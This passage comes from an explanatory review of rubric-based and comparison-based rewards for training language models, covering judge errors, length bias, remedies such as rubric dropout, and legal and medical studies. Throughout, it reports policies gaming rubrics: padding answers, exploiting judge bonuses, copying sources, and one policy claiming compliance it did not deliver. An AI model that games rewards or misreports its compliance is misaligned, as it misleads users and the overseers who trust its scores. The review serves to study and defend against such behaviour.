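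There was a similar decline on HealthBench, which uses a different judge and rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and had barely declined by step 450. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

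The panel is not always right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical experts on a fixed set of answers. The strong training judge did about as well as the panel members, and the weak judge scored only about four points lower. A small difference in accuracy on fixed answers can therefore become large once a policy trains against the judge.

### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

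The researchers collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel had rejected and used language models to classify the errors. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe. These invented answers illustrate the three kinds of error:

| Judge's error | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns the mark | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | Warns of bleeding and suggests another painkiller | "Taking both makes bleeding more likely." | 36% |
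| Assumes something the answer leaves unstated | Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | "This combination calls for caution." | 35% |
| Accepts a related but different claim | Says the combination can cause stomach bleeding | "Ibuprofen can upset the stomach." | 29% |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. About a third of errors occurred when a criterion combined several requirements and the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria should prevent many of these errors without a better judge.

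### When the marks are right but the answer is worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the starting model on 500 prompts. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges had no rubric, they preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

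| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges who compared answers without a rubric were still told to mark down padding, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The comparison was therefore not neutral, because these instructions work like a short rubric that penalises what the training rubrics mostly ignored. No people took part, so the result does not show that patients or doctors would prefer the starting model. But the fall in factual correctness is a serious loss in medical advice, whether or not longer answers are better.

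The effect was smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the same policy's overall rating was 0.24 points below the starting model's. On test prompts from the policy's own training collection, it was 1.02 points below.

### Why criteria that reward mentions favour long answers

Most criteria in these rubrics reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or forbid unwanted content carried 8.6%.

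Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine are met by mentioning a particular item, and the tenth requires the answer to contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer that mentions three of the nine items scores 4. A long answer that mentions six but makes four false statements scores 6. The long answer loses the accuracy point with its first false statement, so the other three don't lower its score. Each extra sentence might add another point, and the rubric has no penalty for length.

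The trained policy's answers changed as this arithmetic predicts. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. By weight, they met 42.5% of the mention criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content, down from 51.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

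Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether answers that earned more marks also contained more errors. They compared answers to the same prompt over the course of training, because hard prompts produce both fewer marks and more errors, which would distort a comparison between prompts. When answers to the same prompt met more mention criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers suggest testing the cause by reweighting the criteria or adding penalties.

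Developers should test any such penalty before relying on it. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, using easily computed measures such as word overlap as stand-ins for judges' criteria. Adding a format penalty, a common defence against gaming, led to a copying rate of 99%, compared with 27% when the system only cleaned up the output. On medical research questions, the trained models stated the right answer 21% of the time, down from 51% before training. A judge that checks only faithfulness to the source would still rate the copied text highly.

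### What the proof about fixed criteria shows

Adding criteria can close particular gaps, but no finite list can cover every possible idea of quality. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any such list, there is some true measure of quality that no weighted sum of the scores on those criteria can track.

Suppose a user asks which of two jobs to take. The rubric gives one mark for recommending job A and another for recommending job B, but a good answer recommends exactly one:

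| Answer recommends | Mark for A | Mark for B | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of answer are equally common, answers that recommend A have an average quality of 0.5, and so do answers that don't. The same is true of B. So no choice of weights predicts quality better than giving every answer the same score.

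A third criterion, for recommending exactly one job, would fix this rubric. The general proof works because *n* marks and a constant can be combined to match at most *n* + 1 independent patterns of quality, while the possible answers allow many more, so there is always a pattern that is uncorrelated with all the marks.

Chen and colleagues treat the theorem as a reason to write new criteria for each task, but it applies to those criteria too. They still produce one score per answer, and the same construction gives a measure of quality that this score fails to track. The theorem doesn't show that such a mismatch is likely. Gupta and colleagues say that it offers insight into how fixed criteria fail and does not refute their use in practice. *Rubrics as Rewards* makes a stronger case for prompt-specific criteria, which did better in training than a generic list.

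### Judges that prefer machine-written papers

Features other than length also mislead judges. In September 2026, Meta's researchers removed a section from published computer-science papers, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), language-model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 generated a rubric for each task, the machine-written section scored higher every time. The rubrics rewarded broad coverage and fluent prose and penalised authors for deliberate omissions.

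Meta's remedy, described in its paper *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), is to learn rubrics from expert writing. The team takes a passage by an expert and has a model write a competing version from the same context. It then trains a rubric generator to produce rubrics that score the expert's version as far above the model's as possible, and trains the policy on those rubrics. The cycle repeats until new rubrics no longer score the expert's writing above the model's.

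In a preliminary check with 13 papers, the model's writing at first scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the human writing on held-out papers. After seven rounds of revision, the human writing scored 2.76 points higher. Meta then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In blind tests, researchers rating sections of their own papers preferred it to the untrained version 16 times to 2, and readers of stories preferred it 19 times to 1. It did much worse on Wikipedia articles, where its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale that sets human writing at 10.

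The human evidence consists of 38 judgements, all comparing the model with its earlier version. The method also assumes that the expert's text is better. A rubric trained to separate human from machine writing could learn to recognise machine style instead of poor quality, and the policy would then learn mainly to make its text look human-written. Testing for this requires readers to judge whether the paper is clear and correct, rather than whether a human wrote it.

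### When gaming begins

A policy may start gaming a rubric only after hundreds of training steps, so the absence of gaming early on does not prove that the rubric is safe. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known faults to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. They separately recorded the score without the bonus to see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. Gaming appeared in six of eight combinations of fault and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478.

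The policy began exploiting a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to earn it. On instruction-following tasks, it exploited a bonus for certain words from about step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only from about step 478. A team that checks only the first few hundred steps could therefore miss the problem. Once exploitation started, it usually spread quickly over the next 100 steps. On medical prompts, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

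### How well the remedies work

A stronger training judge is the most direct remedy for undeserved marks. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it also reduced the loss of overall quality, which GPT-5.4 rated without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the science policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model. Using a strong judge to mark every training answer is expensive, so it is worth testing several judges. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria and 91% of science criteria, nearly as often as the model six times its size, although the study didn't include a policy trained with it.

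Rubric dropout costs almost nothing. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the policy cannot count on any one criterion being rewarded every time. All the answers in a GRPO group face the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The researchers trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check the results. These are the stronger judge's scores for 8-billion-parameter policies:

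| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a policy at 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a team can't tell where the peak is. It works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. If three do, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved scores further, but neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

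Changing how criterion scores are combined can stop a policy from earning credit for easy criteria while missing the important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group. In the warfarin example, an answer would get no credit for advising caution unless it also warned about bleeding. This can leave more groups of answers tied at zero, as a veto on critical criteria can.

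Revising rubrics during training can address omissions as they appear. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that do this. OnlineRubrics derives new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with a reference model's. DR Tulu, which trains models to write research reports, adds rules against gaming that it detects during training and rules that reward newly found knowledge. Because these revisions change the reward, a score of 70% at step 300 may come from a harder rubric than 70% at step 100, so developers need a fixed test with a separate judge to measure progress.

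Developers can also search for gaps in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. One such answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are preserved. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

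The repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. They also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings. However, an attacker can reveal only the gaps it tries to exploit, and a policy tries far more answers during training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubric generators in a related way, using questions that cannot be answered from the available evidence. It checks whether a dishonest answer can outscore an honest one under the generated rubric. This tests for the same weakness that led generated rubrics in *RubricBench* to punish honest partial solutions.

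The last remedy is to stop in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it.

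The gap is normally negative. At −0.2, a token is typically about 82% as probable without the rubric as with it, since exp(−0.2) is 0.82. As the gap moves towards zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Those rubric-guided answers are a useful target because even the starting model, when shown the rubric, scored 75% with the panel in medicine, about twice what any weak-judge medical checkpoint scored without it.

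Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With weak judges, the training score ended the run at or near its highest, so it gave no reason to stop. But the gap measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving to the final checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when judging without the rubric.

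## Choosing between comparisons and rubrics

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, judges reversed their rubric-based verdict when they compared whole answers without a rubric. A developer who cannot write a verifier has to choose which kind of judgement to train on. Of the two studies that bear directly on this choice, the one that trained models found that rubrics did better, and the one in which lawyers judged documents found that comparisons did.

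### Training on checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. Its 130,000 instructions came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four small Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

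The policy, a finished 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote two new answers to each instruction. The large model scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, such as whether the text contains a given word, they averaged its result with the large model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item, labeled the answer with the higher weighted score as the winner, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. The policy still learned from comparisons, but they came from checklist scores instead of human raters.

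The baselines used the same procedure, but a reward model or a judge without a checklist picked the winner:

| What picked the winner | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
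| Judge with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first two tests measure how well answers meet stated requirements, and the last two measure win rates on general requests, adjusted for style or length. Only the checklists improved all four scores, but the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general requests. On IFEval, where programs check the requirements, Skywork lowered the strictest score from 72.5 to 68.0, while the checklists left it almost unchanged at 72.6.

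One example suggests why the checklist helped. Without it, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and to a garbled string in several languages. With a checklist covering accuracy and completeness, the judge's average score was 95.2 for the correct translation and 0 for the garbled string.

The title claims more than these results support. The reward models came from the Gemma and Llama families, while the policy and the judge were both Qwen models. Malik and colleagues had found that a mismatch between the reward model's family and the policy's can make an otherwise good reward model train the policy badly. The paper also didn't test a reward model trained on comparisons of this policy's own answers, which a developer using RLHF would normally use. The tests on which checklists did best also resemble checklists.

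The checklist method has other limits. For a base model, ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat scored 55.8 on FollowBench, against 51.7 for checklists. Checklist scores were also poor at picking the preferred answer on safety questions, and Viswanathan and colleagues say the method is no substitute for safety training. Scoring took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut that time by more than half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

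### Lawyers comparing documents

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods as ways of judging answers, without training a model. It used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, including drafting questions for a first client interview and summarising a credit agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and four other qualities.

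The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with a rubric that legal experts had written, or compared the three possible pairs. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order:

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
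| Single pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes the gap look much larger than the second does because it pools many lawyers' judgements. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores less when the rubric doesn't capture what separates the answers, since every lawyer then misses it too. Two answers from different levels earned the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. A reward model also pools many comparisons, so the first row is relevant to training as well as grading.

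All eight AI judges tested also did better with comparisons than with the rubric, which matters because AI judges would do most of the scoring in training. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, put 89.0% of pairs in the intended order when comparing them and 46.5% when scoring them with the rubric.

When GPT-5.4 graded the answers, deductions for errors and irrelevant material explain much of the rubric's failure. Answers at the lowest, intermediate and excellent levels earned an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which the excellent answers outscored the intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. But if GPT-5.4 was right to deduct those points, the problem was the intended order rather than the rubric.

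The human results are another reason to doubt that order. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience barely recovered it by either method, matching it on 55.7% of pairs with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics.

### How much of the advantage was length

The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the same excellent answer but a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

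Suppose that being longer helps the excellent answer by L percentage points, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and everything else about it is worth Q points. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. With equal lengths, lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% that rubrics achieved in the main study. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so the experiment doesn't show which method would win on answers of equal length. Nor does it prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they grew.

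Another weakness is that prompting for different quality levels moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas a real memo might be thorough but imprecise. When GPT-5.4 judged answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, comparisons still recovered the intended order more often, by 58% to 45%, but that test did not include lawyers.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the rubrics had not been validated against graded answers. Real answers also differ in which issues they address, and rubrics record those differences. In five of the rubrics, about 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities. Most of those criteria concerned completeness, and a rubric that mainly tests completeness gives little credit for sound judgement.

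Even a perfect ranking doesn't show why one answer won or give a grade that stays the same when the other answers change. Nagl therefore prefers rubrics for exams, where German law requires examiners to give the essential reasons for a grade. Marks on separate criteria similarly help a developer find out why a policy got worse.

Rubrics can miss fatal errors, though. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three machine-written court judgments at 85 to 90 out of 100. The examination committee had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

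Which method makes better use of expert time depends on how many answers need scoring. Experts spent about three hours on each task and its rubric for one Chinese legal benchmark. In that time, experts working at the pace of the lawyers in JudgmentBench could make about 94 comparisons. The rubric can then score any number of answers to its own task. The comparisons can train a reward model that also scores answers to other tasks, though it is less certain what the model has learned.

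To settle which method works better, researchers could have the same experts write rubrics and make comparisons for the same tasks, train one policy on the rubrics and another on the comparisons, and ask other experts to judge the results. Neither study did this, although JudgmentBench's public data contains both kinds of judgement and could be used for a small version of the experiment.

### Judges that learn from comparisons

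Developers can use comparisons to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict, instead of fitting a Bradley-Terry model. They show it two answers that a rater has compared, sample several assessments, and reward the ones whose verdict matches the rater's. Because the rater's choice serves as an answer key, this amounts to RLVR applied to judging.

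In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as a generative reward model, using GRPO with eight sampled assessments for each of 128 prompts per step. The data came from HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena votes and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA chose this design because several recent studies had found that generative reward models handle new kinds of answers better than Bradley-Terry models, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

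In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the model reads a conversation and two possible answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. During training, NVIDIA has it compare every pair of answers that the policy wrote to a prompt, so 16 answers require 120 comparisons. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length and gives a bonus to good short answers.

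*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models were more accurate than generative ones at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but generative ones improved much more between 7 and 32 billion. Accuracy on a fixed test can mislead with generative models, as it does with scalar ones. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, reinforcement learning raised a judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when they trained policies with a trained and an untrained reasoning judge, the policy trained with the untrained judge caught up late in the run.

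### What developers do now

DeepSeek-V4 goes a step further by making the policy its own judge. DeepSeek still uses rules and software tests for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it prepares training data with rubrics and has dropped the scalar reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* gives only a short account of the method, which in outline works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
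2. The same network, now acting as the judge, assesses each answer with the rubric as a guide.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring answers more probable.
4. Reinforcement learning also trains the network's judging, so that it improves at both jobs together.

DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust, because the judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability, and that a small but varied set of human annotations is enough. It gives no figures for either claim in its description of the method. It also doesn't explain how the annotations enter the training, though the obvious way would be to reward judgements that agree with them. DeepSeek has therefore removed the scalar reward model but still relies on human judgement, both in the annotations and in whatever standards the rubrics express.

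The design has two risks that a separate judge would reduce. If the policy has learned a falsehood, it will probably accept it when judging. And because the judge changes during training, a rising score may mean that it has become more lenient. A developer who copies this design should have saved versions of the policy rated by a fixed outside judge and by some people.

NVIDIA was still using RLHF in 2026. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, published in March, includes an RLHF stage that reuses the preference data from Nemotron 3 Nano.

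Preferences can also shape a model before reinforcement learning starts. For the chat examples used to fine-tune *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another company's model wrote several answers to each prompt, and NVIDIA's generative reward model picked the best.

The online retailer Shopee uses a simpler reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter judge on general preference data and 19,000 online shopping examples, then freezing it. When a reference answer exists, the policy earns 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as the reference and 0 if not.

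Even so, the use of rubrics and verifiers has grown. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists only supervised fine-tuning and RLVR for the smaller of NVIDIA's two October models. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. In that study, further training on one of Surge AI's software datasets, without preference data, raised the larger model's score on a programming benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. But NVIDIA had already post-trained that model, largely following the Nemotron 3 Ultra recipe for its chat examples, so preferences had probably already influenced it.

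These recipes all come from companies that publish much of their method. Lambert says frontier laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, which gives them a reason not to disclose how much they use. The open recipes show that some developers still used preference data in 2026, but not how much it contributes to the leading closed models.

### Combining comparisons with rubrics

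Developers can turn comparisons into rubrics, as OpenRubrics does for text. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to image tasks. It drafts five rubrics for each comparison, discards those that don't lead to the human choice, and merges related criteria from the rest into a compact set. In training, a judge uses these criteria to compare two outputs, and the winner gets a fixed reward and the loser a fixed penalty.

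*EnGRICH* (2026) turns the critiques people write when they explain a choice into reusable criteria, then applies those criteria to comparisons without explanations. The criteria help train a generative reward model to reach its verdicts for good reasons, and they aren't needed after training. This is a good argument for paying raters to write a sentence or two about each choice.

Criteria drawn from comparisons have a blind spot, however. If both answers ignore the same requirement, nothing in the comparison reveals it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, therefore have a model write the rubric from the instruction alone. It separates hard rules, which an answer either meets or breaks, from principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The judge sees one answer at a time and can run a program to check anything countable. The reward is

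number of hard rules met + average principle score / 101.

The second term is always below 1, so good style can never make up for a broken rule.

One test prompt asked for an answer containing the letter p at least 15 times. The first answer had 16 and the second had 13. Liu and Wang's judge used a program to count the p's and chose the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an earlier system, had written the same rule, but its judge could only read the answers, and it chose the second all six times.

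Liu and Wang still used comparisons, but only as a filter. A larger model wrote a rubric for each of 41,388 prompts and scored two answers with a known preference, without being told which had won. The researchers kept the 73% of cases in which the scores agreed with the preference, and trained small models with 4 billion parameters on them. They then compared the result with two 8-billion-parameter systems that learn criteria from winning and losing answers and judge in pairs:

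| Source of the reward | Accuracy on preference tests | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM, judging pairs | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, judging pairs | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| Rubrics from the task | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| The same, with a rubric writer trained further to match preferences | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The last two columns are average test scores. Rubric-ARM predicted preferences better than Rubric-RM, but GRPO training with it made the policy worse than it was at the start. The policy learned to claim that it had followed instructions. On a test with 541 instructions, 56 of its answers ended with an explicit claim of this kind, compared with one from the starting policy, while the share of answers that actually complied fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Such claims don't affect the result of a program that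 counts letters. The two approaches differ in their rubrics, judges, tools and underlying models, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The last row shows the risk of fitting rubrics too closely to comparisons. Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer further by rewarding it whenever its rubric reproduced a human preference. On instruction-following prompts, its F1 agreement with experts' rubrics then fell from 46.3 to 38.1. It dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, in favour of general qualities such as accuracy. Graded qualities produce fewer ties between two answers, so rubrics that used them received more reward even when they described the task less well.

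Giving a judge a second answer for comparison does not always help when it already has a rubric. Nagl reviews a study of 205 student answers from four US law-school exams, in which GPT-5 agreed with the professors' grades no better when it used the rubric to compare answers than when it used the rubric to score each answer separately.

Developers can cautiously combine the two by writing rubrics from the task and keeping a set of expert comparisons, with the experts' reasons, only for testing. When the rubric and the experts disagree, someone should read both answers. If the experts noticed something the rubric lacks, the developer can add a criterion. If they preferred an answer because it was longer or sounded more confident, the rubric should stay as it is.

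### Matching the signal to the task

A general assistant needs several of these signals, because its users ask for different kinds of work. The table gives a starting point for each kind.

| Task | Signal | Reason | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one checkable answer | Verifier | It is cheap and applies the same standard every time | Hand-check samples of accepted and rejected answers, and train a second copy on random rewards |
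| Software and office work with tools | Environment with hidden tests | A convincing final message can hide a failed job | Include tasks with no honest solution and count how many the model passes |
| Instructions with several explicit requirements | Rubric written from the task, with programs for anything countable | An answer can meet some requirements and miss others | Give the judge answers that falsely claim to comply |
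| Advice with known essential content, such as medical advice | Rubric based on an expert's reference answer, with vetoes for dangerous errors | Experts can name the essential points in advance | Ask experts to compare answers from before and after training without the rubric, and count false statements |
| Expert work whose quality is hard to list, such as legal strategy | Experts' comparisons, with written reasons | Experts may recognise quality that they cannot fully describe | Repeat some comparisons with the difference in length reversed |
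| Humour, fiction and tone | Comparisons, used through a reward model or a trained judge | Readers' reactions are the goal | Collect fresh comparisons during training and measure variety |
| Requests that the model may need to refuse | Written rules, added to a reward for helpfulness | Rules can penalise both unsafe answers and needless refusals | Test harmful requests alongside safe ones that look similar |
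| Questions on which people's values differ | Rubric that states a deliberately chosen default | A single score learned from votes can hide harm to a minority | Break down raters' choices by group, and ask the model for the opposite view |
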